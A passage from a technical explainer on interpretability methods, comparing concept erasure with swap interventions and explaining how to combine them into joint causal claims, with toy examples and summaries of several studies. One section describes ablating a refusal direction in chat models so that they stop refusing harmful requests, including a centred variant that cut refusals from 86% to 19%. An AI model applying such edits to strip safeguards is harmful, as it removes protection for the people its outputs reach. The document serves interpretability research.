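where $\kappa$ is the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $w$. Removal has $t = 1$, and a mirror edit has $t = 2$, which makes the factor exactly 1. If $\kappa$ is 0.6 or −0.6, removal multiplies the remaining scores by 1.25. This makes the model more confident, but it can't change which word comes first.

### Collateral damage

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that an eraser can remove a correlated concept along with the target even when the target is easy to isolate. In their setting, some features carry only the concept, others carry only the model's main task, and a probe could predict the concept perfectly from the concept features alone. But a linear probe that maximises the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest hidden states,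 will still use the task features if they separate the concept's values among those nearest states.

The states $(u, v)$ from the earlier comparison of erasers, where $v$ stood for the verb, show why. The plural states were $(3, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and the singular ones were $(-1, 1)$ and $(-3, -1)$. A probe that uses only $u$ classifies all four correctly, but $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ are only 1 away from its boundary. A probe that uses $u - v$ is equally accurate, but all four states are 1.41 away from its boundary, so training favours it.

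Now suppose the model chooses the verb from $v$ alone and never uses number. Removing the direction of $u - v$ changes $v$ to 2 and 0 for the plural states and to 0 and −2 for the singular ones. Two of the four states no longer favour either verb. The edit also makes the verb score depend on number, which it didn't before.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma tested for this damage in classifiers they had trained on data with only one value of the concept, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. They then ran INLP on the hidden states to erase the concept, without changing the classifiers. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Its accuracy fell to chance whenever the contradiction and negation labels were correlated in the data used for INLP. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60%.

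On artificial sentences, where the concept was sentence length, accuracy fell to 50% even without a correlation. Stopping the erasure early didn't solve the problem. When the two labels matched in 80% of examples and accuracy was just starting to drop, changing a sentence's length altered the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than it had before the erasure.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma conclude that amnesic probing will wrongly indicate that such classifiers use the concept. They are right that a drop in accuracy alone would be misleading, but Elazar and colleagues also ran two controls, removing random directions and giving the labels back. The first is a weak safeguard here, because removing a few random directions out of 768 would barely affect the information about the verb. Giving the labels back is more useful, since a plural subject doesn't determine which verb fits.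 Even so, if number and verb match in 80% of sentences, a new output layer could get 80% right by predicting the verb from the number. Accuracy has to recover to above 80% before the missing labels can explain the damage.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, measured how much a random control can miss. The experiment tested whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on a hint in the prompt that named a wrong option. In one model, editing along a direction fitted to the hint had a larger effect than editing along a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, with edits of similar size. Eftekharizadeh therefore doesn't claim to have shown that the model uses the hint. Scrambling the labels also breaks their link with correlated concepts, so this control can't rule out that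 a correlated concept produced the effect.

An interchange intervention can hide the same damage. If the subspace contains the verb as well as the number, erasing it removes the information about which verb to predict. But if the base is "The boys with the keys [MASK] the door" and the source has "boy" instead of "boys", both sentences call for the same verb, so the swap puts the right verb back. Researchers can check for this by repeating the swap with a source that calls for a different verb. If the model now predicts the source's verb, the subspace contains more than number.

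A gentler eraser only reduces the problem. Suppose $u$ is exactly 2 or −2, $v$ is 1 for "open" and −1 for "lock", and 80% of plural sentences take "open" while 80% of singular ones take "lock". The average of $v$ then differs between singular and plural, so LEACE has to change $v$. In a plural sentence with "open", $v$ falls from 1 to 0.4, so the right verb is still ahead, but by less. The researcher can also fit the eraser to sentences in which number and verb are unrelated.

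### Missing information and misleading information

Every erasure replaces the old value with another, even if it is only zero or an average. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways this can harm a model. It can delete information that later layers need, or it can give them wrong information, which the paper calls spoofing. Spoofing may lead the model to treat the sentence as a different one, or produce signals so inconsistent that the model behaves as it never did in training.

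The paper's example is a model with two inputs and two labels that relies entirely on one component. Without that component's information, the model should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. (The paper prints $\log 0.5$, which is negative.) If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

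That insertion is a swap. Misleading the model is the purpose of a swap, but it is a flaw in an erasure, which should measure only what the missing information costs. Li and Janson's solution, optimal ablation, uses the replacement that does the least harm. They mainly apply it to whole components, but they also describe a version for subspaces. In the notation used here, it is

$$h_{\text{optimal}} = (I-P)h + a^{*}, \qquad a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\text{edited output},\ \text{original output})\big]$$

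where $L$ measures how far the edit changes the model's output. The constant $a^{*}$ lies in the concept subspace and is the same for every sentence, so it contains no information about any particular one.

No replacement chosen independently of the sentence can do less harm on average than the least harmful constant. If a researcher inserts random values, the expected harm is an average of the harm each value would do as a constant, so it can't be lower than the smallest of these. Li and Janson therefore attribute any harm above that minimum to spoofing.

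The researchers compared methods on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model must choose the right one of two names to complete a sentence. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much harm as inserting the average value, 18% as much as inserting a value from a random prompt, and 11% as much as inserting zero. They reasoned that most of the harm from the usual methods came from the inserted value.

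Li and Janson also ranked the components by the effect of a kind of swap, copying in values from a matching prompt with other names. This ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the one from optimal ablation, 0.83 with the one from averages, and 0.59 with the one from zeros. A better replacement therefore reduces the disagreement between removing and swapping.

Optimal ablation also helps to identify a model that uses the strength of $u$ but not its sign. When the score is $\lvert u\rvert v$, the best constant is 2 or −2, and inserting it in every sentence does no harm. When the score depends on the sign of $u$, no constant suits both singular and plural sentences. But the test sentences need to include both. If all of them were plural, the best constant would be the plural value, and the erasure would look harmless in either model.

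Li and Janson acknowledge that some components may have no neutral value, so some spoofing can remain. The constant might also activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. In that case, optimal ablation would understate how much the model relies on the component, much as it would if a backup took over.

No ordinary sentence corresponds to an erased grammatical number, but this alone doesn't make an erasure misleading. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer almost determine the value of any one neuron, so nearly every edit, including a swap, creates a combination the model has never processed. The effect on the answer depends on how later layers respond to that combination. Checking that the concept is gone doesn't show how they will respond because, as Saillenfest notes, a function that sends every hidden state to the same point erases the concept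 perfectly, along with everything else.

### Measuring from the wrong origin

Whether a value of zero is neutral depends on where the hidden states lie. Dang and Ngo tested a common edit that takes the direction between two average hidden states and sets each state's component along it to zero. They applied it at the last layer of eight chat models to stop them from refusing harmful requests. Llama-3.2-3B still began 86% of its answers with a refusal, and Gemma-2-9B produced repetitive text on half of the prompts.

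Erasure can damage the answer because hidden states at the last layer share a large common part, which puts them all far from zero. Suppose the state is $(10, 0)$ for an ordinary request and $(7, 4)$ for a harmful one, where the first number is the common part and the second represents refusal. The direction from the first state to the second is $(-0.6, 0.8)$, so it includes some of the common part.

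| Edit | Harmful request | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|
| None | (7, 4) | (10, 0) |
| Set the component to zero | (6.4, 4.8) | (6.4, 4.8) |
| Set the component to its ordinary average | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Take the common part out of the direction, then set the component to zero | (7, 0) | (10, 0) |

With these invented numbers, setting the component to zero does not remove refusal from the harmful request, and it adds refusal to the ordinary one. The last row shows centred ablation, which Dang and Ngo propose as a remedy. It reduced the share of answers that began with a refusal from 86% to 19% in Llama-3.2-3B, and repetition from 50% to 1% in Gemma-2-9B.

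The model repeats itself because an edit at the last layer adds a multiple of the same list of word scores at every step. If that multiple is larger than the spread of the model's own scores, the same few words score highest each time.

Moving the origin instead, as in the third row, sometimes stopped refusals more effectively. But on the three models where the direction overlapped most with the common part, it substantially changed answers to ordinary requests more often, by 39 to 46 percentage points. The size of the common part varies between prompts, and that variation still affects this method.

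An interchange intervention avoids much of this problem because the value it inserts comes from a real hidden state. With an ordinary request as the source, it turns $(7, 4)$ into $(10, 0)$. A mirror edit through zero has the same problem as erasure and gives $(5.8, 5.6)$. Before trusting a drop after erasure, a researcher can check how far the average hidden state lies from zero along the direction, then repeat the edit with a different origin or a centred direction.

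The exact account applies only to removing a single direction at the last layer, and only one of the eight models collapsed. Within those limits, Dang and Ngo found that the direction that best separated the two kinds of request was the least effective one to remove, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to which direction to erase.

Broken text can easily be mistaken for a change in behaviour. One automatic judge rated 98.3% of the repetitive outputs from Gemma-2-9B as harmful and another rated 1.7% as harmful, although their ratings largely matched on fluent text.

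### A lesion that almost anything could undo

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a removal that had a large effect but did not support the obvious causal interpretation. The researchers switched off attention heads in 11 models until the models' answers resembled the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. This produced 54 successful lesions. They also computed directions for aphasia and two of its types by subtracting the average hidden state for healthy speakers' transcripts from the average for patients' transcripts.

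Adding one of these directions to an intact model often produced the intended type of speech. For each of the two types, at least one of two experts recognised it in 58% of the answers. Removing the matching direction after every layer of a lesioned model undid 53 of the 54 lesions, so that a classifier no longer assigned the answer to the targeted type. These results seem to show that the lesions acted through the directions.

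The controls contradict this. Removing a random direction undid 50 or 51 lesions. After removal of the matching direction, the classifier labelled 52 of the 53 answers as scrambled text and none as healthy speech. The classifier overstates the damage somewhat, since it also labelled 13 of the 54 answers from intact models as scrambled. But a separate check found that 35 of the 53 answers were not fluent.

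Removing the matching direction from the intact models changed all 54 answers and made 20 of them fail the fluency check. In three cases, removing the aphasia direction even made an intact model's answer count as aphasic.

The researchers did not record how much each removal took out of the hidden states, so the random directions may have removed less. In other tests, they added directions with a negative sign and matched the sizes of the edits. The lesion's own direction undid the lesion in 95% of these tests and random directions did so in 91%, so there was little sign that the effect was specific to the lesion's direction.

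The measure of success was too easy to satisfy, because almost any disturbance can stop an answer from resembling one type of aphasia. A stricter test would require the removal to restore healthy speech and to leave an intact model's speech unchanged.

### Swaps that fail

Sometimes the model does need the concept, but the swap fails to change the information the model uses. The learned subspace may be wrong, as when the DAS directions that Kumon and Yanaka tested stopped working well on new sentences. A researcher can check this by copying the whole hidden state at the site from the same source. If this changes the answer but copying the subspace doesn't, the subspace is wrong or incomplete. If neither changes the answer, the model may be reading the concept from another token.

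*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes what seems to be a swap at the wrong token. The models had to track which objects were in which boxes. The researchers applied an edit similar to AlterRep at the token that names the box, trying to reverse a signal that an object had been removed. The edit failed, and they conclude that the models use a signal attached to the object, whichever box it was in. Erasing the signal at the box token had also failed, so the two methods' results did not conflict.

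The erasure and swap results would conflict if the researcher erased the concept at every token but swapped it at only one. Suppose the gap contributes 1 to the score for "open" and the subject noun contributes 2. Erasing grammatical number at both lowers the score from 3 to 0. Swapping it at the gap alone lowers the score only to 1, so the model still answers "open", while swapping it at both lowers the score to −3 and changes the answer. The two edits must cover the same tokens for their results to be comparable.

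A swap also leaves the answer unchanged if the base and source call for the same answer. This can be hard to notice when the researcher is wrong about what the site carries, as in the earlier example of a site that carries only whether the subject and the nearest noun match in number. The researcher should therefore include sources that differ from the base in each property the site might carry, and count only the pairs for which the proposed explanation predicts a new answer.

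## How can erasure and swapping be combined into one causal claim?

To combine the two methods, a researcher applies each edit separately to the same subspace, at the same site and on the same sentences, then counts how many sentences pass both tests. Separate success rates for the two edits aren't enough, because the sentences that pass one test may not be the ones that pass the other.

### The procedure

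The test works best on pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept's value, such as "The boys with the keys [MASK] the door" and "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door". After a perfect erasure, nothing distinguishes the two sentences, so the model chooses the same verb form for both, and that form is right for only one of them. A pair passes the erasure test if the model gives both sentences the same form after the edit, and the swap test if it gives each sentence the form that fits the other.

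1. Choose one site and one concept subspace, using sentences that play no further part in the experiment. Write down what each edit should do to the answers.
2. Check the edits with probes on held-out sentences. After erasure, a newly trained probe should do no better than always guessing the most common value. After a swap, a probe that played no part in making the edit should predict the new value. Probes for other concepts should predict the same values as before.
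3. Erase the concept in both sentences of each pair and record the model's answers.
4. Swap the concept in both directions, from singular to plural and from plural to singular.
5. Swap everything at the site except the subspace.
6. Repeat the erasure and the swaps with the same number of random directions, and with directions fitted to shuffled labels. Match the size of these edits to the size of the real ones.
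7. Repeat the tests on new words and sentence structures without refitting the subspace.

Swapping everything except the subspace keeps the base's concept part and takes the rest from the source:

$$h_{\text{rest}} = Ph_{\text{base}} + (I-P)h_{\text{source}}$$

In the original toy model, the base for "open" was $(2, 5)$ and the source for "barks" was $(-2, 1)$. This edit gives $(2, 1)$, so the model predicts "bark". The verb comes from the source, but its number still comes from the base, as expected if the subspace contains all the number information at the site.

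The next table shows the results of applying the edit to three small networks from earlier sections: the original toy model, the one with a second copy of number in $pq$, and the one with a misleading diagonal direction. In the third network, the edits cover only $h_1$ and $h_2$, and $h_3$ bypasses the site. The base is plural, the source is singular, and a positive score favours the plural.

| Copied from the singular sentence | Original toy model | Second copy in $pq$ | Diagonal direction |
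|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| The subspace | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| Everything except the subspace | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Everything at the site | −3 | −4 | 2 |

Swapping the subspace reverses the answer in all three networks. Copying the rest of the site has no effect in the original toy model, but it lowers the score from 4 to 2 when there is a second copy. That drop doesn't change the answer, so the researcher has to record scores as well as answers. With the diagonal direction, copying the rest of the site raises the score from 2 to 6. Copying the whole site has no effect because the two parts change the score in opposite directions and cancel out.

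This edit produces the same hidden state as swapping the subspace in the other direction, but in a different run. At BERT's last layer, the prediction at the gap depends only on the hidden state there, so the two edits give the same answer. At earlier layers the answers can differ, because the other tokens come from the plural sentence in one run and the singular sentence in the other.

### The four outcomes

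An edit "works" in the table below if pairs pass its test much more often than they do with the control directions.

| Result | Strongest claim | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | On these pairs, the model needs the value at this site, and changing the value changes the answer to match | Try new words and sentence structures |
| Only erasure works | The model needs something that the eraser removed | Move the value from singular to plural in steps, and copy the whole hidden state from the same source |
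| Only the swap works | The value at this site can change the answer | Copy the whole component, reduce the swap to an ordinary size, and edit possible second copies together |
| Neither works | The model doesn't need these directions at this site for these pairs | Copy the whole hidden state, then try other tokens and layers |

Erasing the concept and swapping its value may both leave the model's behavior unchanged. This is evidence that the model doesn't rely on the concept only if newly trained probes can't read the concept after the erasure. If they still can, the result is evidence only about the edited directions.

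### Why the results must be joined

Suppose 60 of 100 pairs pass the erasure test and 60 pass the swap test. If the same pairs pass both, the joint count is 60. But at most 40 pairs fail each test, so as many as 80 could fail at least one, and the joint count could be as low as 20. In general, if a share $e$ passes the erasure test and a share $s$ passes the swap test, the share $b$ that passes both satisfies

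$$\max(0,\ e+s-1)\ \le\ b\ \le\ \min(e,s)$$

If the two results were unrelated, we would expect 36 of the 100 pairs to pass both tests. There is usually no reason to assume they are unrelated, since a long sentence or an unusual noun could affect both tests.

If 60 of 100 pairs pass each test, the conclusion depends on how many pass both. If the same 60 pass both tests and the other 40 pass neither, the model probably uses the site for some kinds of sentence, and the researcher can look for what those 60 have in common. If only 20 pass both, another 40 pass only the erasure test and 40 pass only the swap test. The combined claim then holds for just a fifth of the pairs, even though each test succeeds on most of them. The separate pass rates are enough to support the combined claim for most pairs only when both are very high. If 95 pairs pass each test, at least 90 must pass both.

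### Joint rates in vision-language models

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, measured joint rates in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B pictures of national flags and asked for each country's capital. They also asked the same question with a plain grey image. They kept only the flags for which the model answered correctly when shown the flag and incorrectly when shown the grey image.

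They built each concept subspace from directions associated with words. A word's direction is the one in which a small change to the hidden state most raises, on average, that word's output score. For each country, they selected the words whose directions together best reconstruct the part of the hidden state specific to its flag. The 25 words for Canada include "Canada", "Canadian" and "maple".

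To test necessity, they copied the subspace's contents from the grey-image run into the flag run and checked whether the answer became wrong. To test sufficiency, they copied the contents from the flag run into the grey-image run and checked whether the answer became right. If $N_i$ is 1 when flag $i$ passes the necessity test and 0 otherwise, and $S_i$ does the same for sufficiency, the rates over $n$ flags are

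$$\mathrm{NR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i N_i,\qquad \mathrm{SR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i S_i,\qquad \mathrm{NSR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i N_iS_i$$

With 35 directions for the country, about 85% of flags passed the sufficiency test, but only 15% passed both the sufficiency and necessity tests. So for about 70% of flags, the country's part of the hidden state could restore the right capital, but the model didn't need it to produce that capital. The two published figures also imply that between 15% and 30% of flags passed the necessity test, because only about 15% failed the sufficiency test. The experiment started with 50 flags, so 15% is at most seven or eight flags.

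Both tests are interchange interventions rather than erasures as defined here, but the necessity test comes close to erasure because the grey image shows no country. It is therefore useful to compare it with another of Huang and Wang's experiments, in which they copied in a different country. When they replaced Canada's part with Australia's, for example, the model answered "Canberra" instead of "Ottawa". With as few as five directions per country, the swap changed nearly every capital to the intended one, and success stayed high with larger sets of directions.

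On the same model and question, inserting another country changes nearly every answer, while inserting the contents from a grey image changes few. This is a case where only the swap works. The comparison isn't exact, because the swaps covered the directions for both countries, while the necessity test covered only those for the original country. Huang and Wang suggest that other components may also support the original answer. If so, their support is enough to preserve "Ottawa" when Canada's part is missing, but not when Australia's part replaces it.

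They also copied the whole hidden state between flags. Across seven questions about the country, including its currency and internet domain, this always produced the intended answer. Copying only the subspace worked less well for telephone calling codes, even with the largest set of directions, so some of what the model uses to answer that question must lie outside the subspace.

When Huang and Wang edited the directions for the capital instead of the country, the larger sets of directions restored nearly every answer, and most flags that passed the necessity test passed both tests. This is weaker evidence of reliance than it appears, because a direction chosen for raising the score of "Ottawa" will tend to produce "Ottawa" wherever a researcher inserts it. Huang and Wang avoided this problem in the experiments that swapped countries by keeping words for the answer out of the subspace.

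The country test was repeated on nine models from three families, using 25 directions in each model. The joint rate was below the sufficiency rate in every model. The necessity rate fell as models got larger in all three families. The sufficiency rate rose with size in Gemma and DeepSeek but fell in Qwen. The necessity rate may have fallen because larger models have more ways to reach the capital, or because 25 directions capture a smaller part of the country in a larger hidden state. Using more directions in the larger models would help separate these explanations.

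### Deleting and adding separately

An ordinary swap removes the old value and inserts a new one in a single step. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, tested the two changes separately. Their prompts require a concept that they don't name. In one, the model must name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so it has to identify a black hole before it can answer "event horizon".

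Each prompt has a partner that asks the same kind of question about a different concept. To find a direction for a concept, Gong and colleagues put its name in a fixed prompt and averaged the model's hidden states over the text that followed. They then edited the original prompt's hidden states in three ways. The delete-only edit removes the direction for the original concept, the add-only edit adds the direction for the partner's concept, and full replacement does both.

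They ran 2,400 trials on each of five models. The table gives the percentages for two of the models. These results come from the version of the method based on the J-lens, an existing technique for reading hidden states as words. An answer counts as present if it is among the model's ten most likely next tokens.

| Model and edit | New answer present | Old answer absent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
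| Llama-3.1-8B, full replacement | 45.5 | 82.8 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, add only | 39.6 | 61.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, delete only | 4.0 | 66.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random direction added | 3.6 | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, full replacement | 60.2 | 96.2 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, add only | 58.0 | 91.7 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, delete only | 5.4 | 58.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, random direction added | 1.7 | 7.3 | 0.8 |

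The delete-only edit, which is an erasure, often removed the old answer but almost never produced the new one, so it gives evidence about necessity that full replacement alone can't. In the smaller Llama, full replacement met both conditions in 38.2% of trials, more than the add-only and delete-only figures combined. In the larger Llama, adding the new concept did nearly as well as full replacement and displaced the old answer more often than deleting the old concept did. Full replacement's success there gives little evidence about whether the model needed the original direction.

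The last column gives the joint rate, the share of trials that met both conditions. From the other two columns alone, we could only infer that this rate was between 28.3% and 45.5% for full replacement in the smaller Llama. However, the table doesn't give joint rates across different edits. In the same model, the old answer disappeared in 66.9% of trials after deletion and the new one appeared in 39.6% after addition, so the share of trials that passed both tests could be anywhere from 6.5% to 39.6%.

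The results also varied between models, with full replacement meeting both conditions in only 15.7% of trials in Qwen3.6-27B. The random directions are a fair control for adding a concept but not for deleting one. A fair control for deletion would require removing a random direction. An answer ranked eleventh counts as absent, so meeting both conditions doesn't mean the model would give the new answer.

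### Removing a direction and adding it

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, studied why Llama-3.3-70B sometimes responds to a request with a clarifying question. The requests, such as one to write a message with an unkind premise, mildly conflicted with values that developers commonly train into models. Llama asked for clarification on 42 of 100 requests. Jalal-Kamali took the average layer-40 hidden state for those 42, just before the response began, and subtracted the average for the others to get one direction.

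To test necessity, Jalal-Kamali set the hidden state's component along this direction to zero at all 80 layers. The experiment ran twice, each time with a direction fitted on one half of the requests and tested on the other.

| Clarifying questions, out of 50 requests | First half tested | Second half tested |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21 | 23 |
| Fitted direction removed | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction removed | 19 | 23 |

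The two fitted directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.82. Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 responses in the first test and 44 in the second, but it didn't change whether the model asked for clarification. A direction fitted to shuffled labels would be a stricter control.

Jalal-Kamali also tracked individual requests. In the first test, removing the fitted direction turned 14 clarifying questions into other responses and 2 other responses into clarifying questions. In the second, it changed 18 responses, all from clarifying questions to other responses. Requests that Llama normally answered were therefore almost unaffected. Llama may answer by default when it has no information along this direction. But zero, the value left by the removal, may also be closer to the usual value for requests that Llama answers, so the edit may have pushed it towards answering.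 Inserting the average value instead of zero would help distinguish these explanations.

To test sufficiency, Jalal-Kamali added the direction to the hidden state at layer 40. The rate of clarifying questions rose from 40% without the edit to 86% at the largest positive strength, and fell to 0% at the largest negative strength. The abstract's "from 0% to 86%" compares these two extremes, so the increase over the unedited model is 46 points. At both extremes, the added vector was about as long as a typical hidden state at that layer. With a vector a quarter of that length, the rate rose only to 50%.

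These results show that the direction can influence Llama's response and that removing it reduces clarifying questions. They don't yet support a single causal claim about one site, because the removal covered 80 layers and the addition covered one. Adding a vector also leaves the old value in place, so it is the add-only edit described above, not a swap. A matching swap would replace the value at those 80 layers with the value from a request of the other kind.

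### Testing an explanation on new inputs

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* used the same probes for erasures and mirror edits. The probes identified whether an object was in a box, had never been there, or had been removed by an instruction such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". The paper trained one set of probes on the hidden state at the object's name and another on the hidden state at the box's number.

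The probes were more accurate at the box's number, but erasures and mirror edits both failed there, which puts that site in the "neither works" row. Erasing the signal at the object's name in the early layers did change CodeLlama-13B's answer. The researchers counted an erasure as fully successful only if the model named the removed object again and still named the other contents of the box. General damage would be unlikely to meet both conditions.

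The researchers report no edits that swap the value at the object's name. The missing test would change "removed" to "present" there, and "present" to "removed" for objects that are still in their boxes.

They tested their explanation on new inputs. If the signal is attached to the object and not to a particular box, the model should treat the object as removed even when the instruction names the wrong box. For example, if the hat is in Box 3 and the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0", the correct answer is that the hat is still in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B left the object out of its answer in 84% of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the signal at the object's name restored the object to the answer in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's. These two recovery rates come from the best layer for each model, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

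This is stronger evidence than success on more sentences of the original kind, because the explanation predicted a mistake that the original task could not reveal. The explanation was less complete for objects that one instruction removed and a later one put back. CodeLlama-13B left these out in 62% of cases, and erasure fixed only 24% of the failures. The researchers suggest that the model also has to track the order of the instructions, and that erasing the signal can't fix errors in that tracking.

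### Why a probe can't be the outcome

The procedure uses probes to check whether an edit changed the hidden state as intended. We can't also use them to test whether the model relies on the concept, because an eraser such as LEACE makes linear probes fail by design, even in a model that never used the concept.

*The Confidence Manifold*, which erases a subspace that separates correct from incorrect answers, illustrates the problem. After erasure, a probe's AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models tested. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The paper's results section accurately calls the subspace "necessary for detection", but its conclusion calls the direction "causal and necessary", which readers could easily take as a claim about the model's behaviour.

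The researchers supplied the answers that the hidden states came from, so the erasure test could not change the model's own answers. The DAS swaps aimed to flip the predicted correctness of an answer, and the paper reports their results as AUC too. Only the steering experiment measured what a model wrote. Adding the direction to Qwen2-7B's hidden states lowered its error rate on a set of misleading questions from 56% to 52%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61%. Random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point.

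Steering therefore shows that the direction can slightly affect how often the model is right. The erasure left little linearly readable information about correctness at that site, which a researcher needs to confirm before testing necessity. To test necessity, the researcher would erase the subspace while the model writes its own answers and see whether its error rate rises above 56%.

### Wording the claim

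A claim should name the site, the inputs and the outcome, because changing any of them could change the result. The three wordings below describe an invented experiment on 500 pairs of sentences, in which the edits passed the probe checks and control directions had little effect.

| Strength | Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Erasure alone | "In 500 pairs with a phrase between subject and verb, the model needed something in this subspace at the gap in layer 10. After erasure, it chose the same verb form for both sentences in 410 pairs." |
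| Medium | Erasure and swaps in both directions, joined pair by pair | "In 380 of these 500 pairs, the model needed the contents of this subspace at the gap in layer 10 to choose the verb form, and swapping them reversed its choice." |
| Strong | The medium evidence, a swap of everything else, and new inputs | "At the gap in layer 10, the model uses the subject's number in this subspace to choose the verb form. Of 500 pairs with phrases and 500 new pairs with relative clauses, 380 and 350 passed both tests. Copying everything else at the site rarely changed the verb's number." |

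The same approach works for published results. For example, an accurate weak claim would be that removing the fitted direction at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B reduced clarifying questions from 44 to 14 across 100 requests that mildly conflicted with common values.
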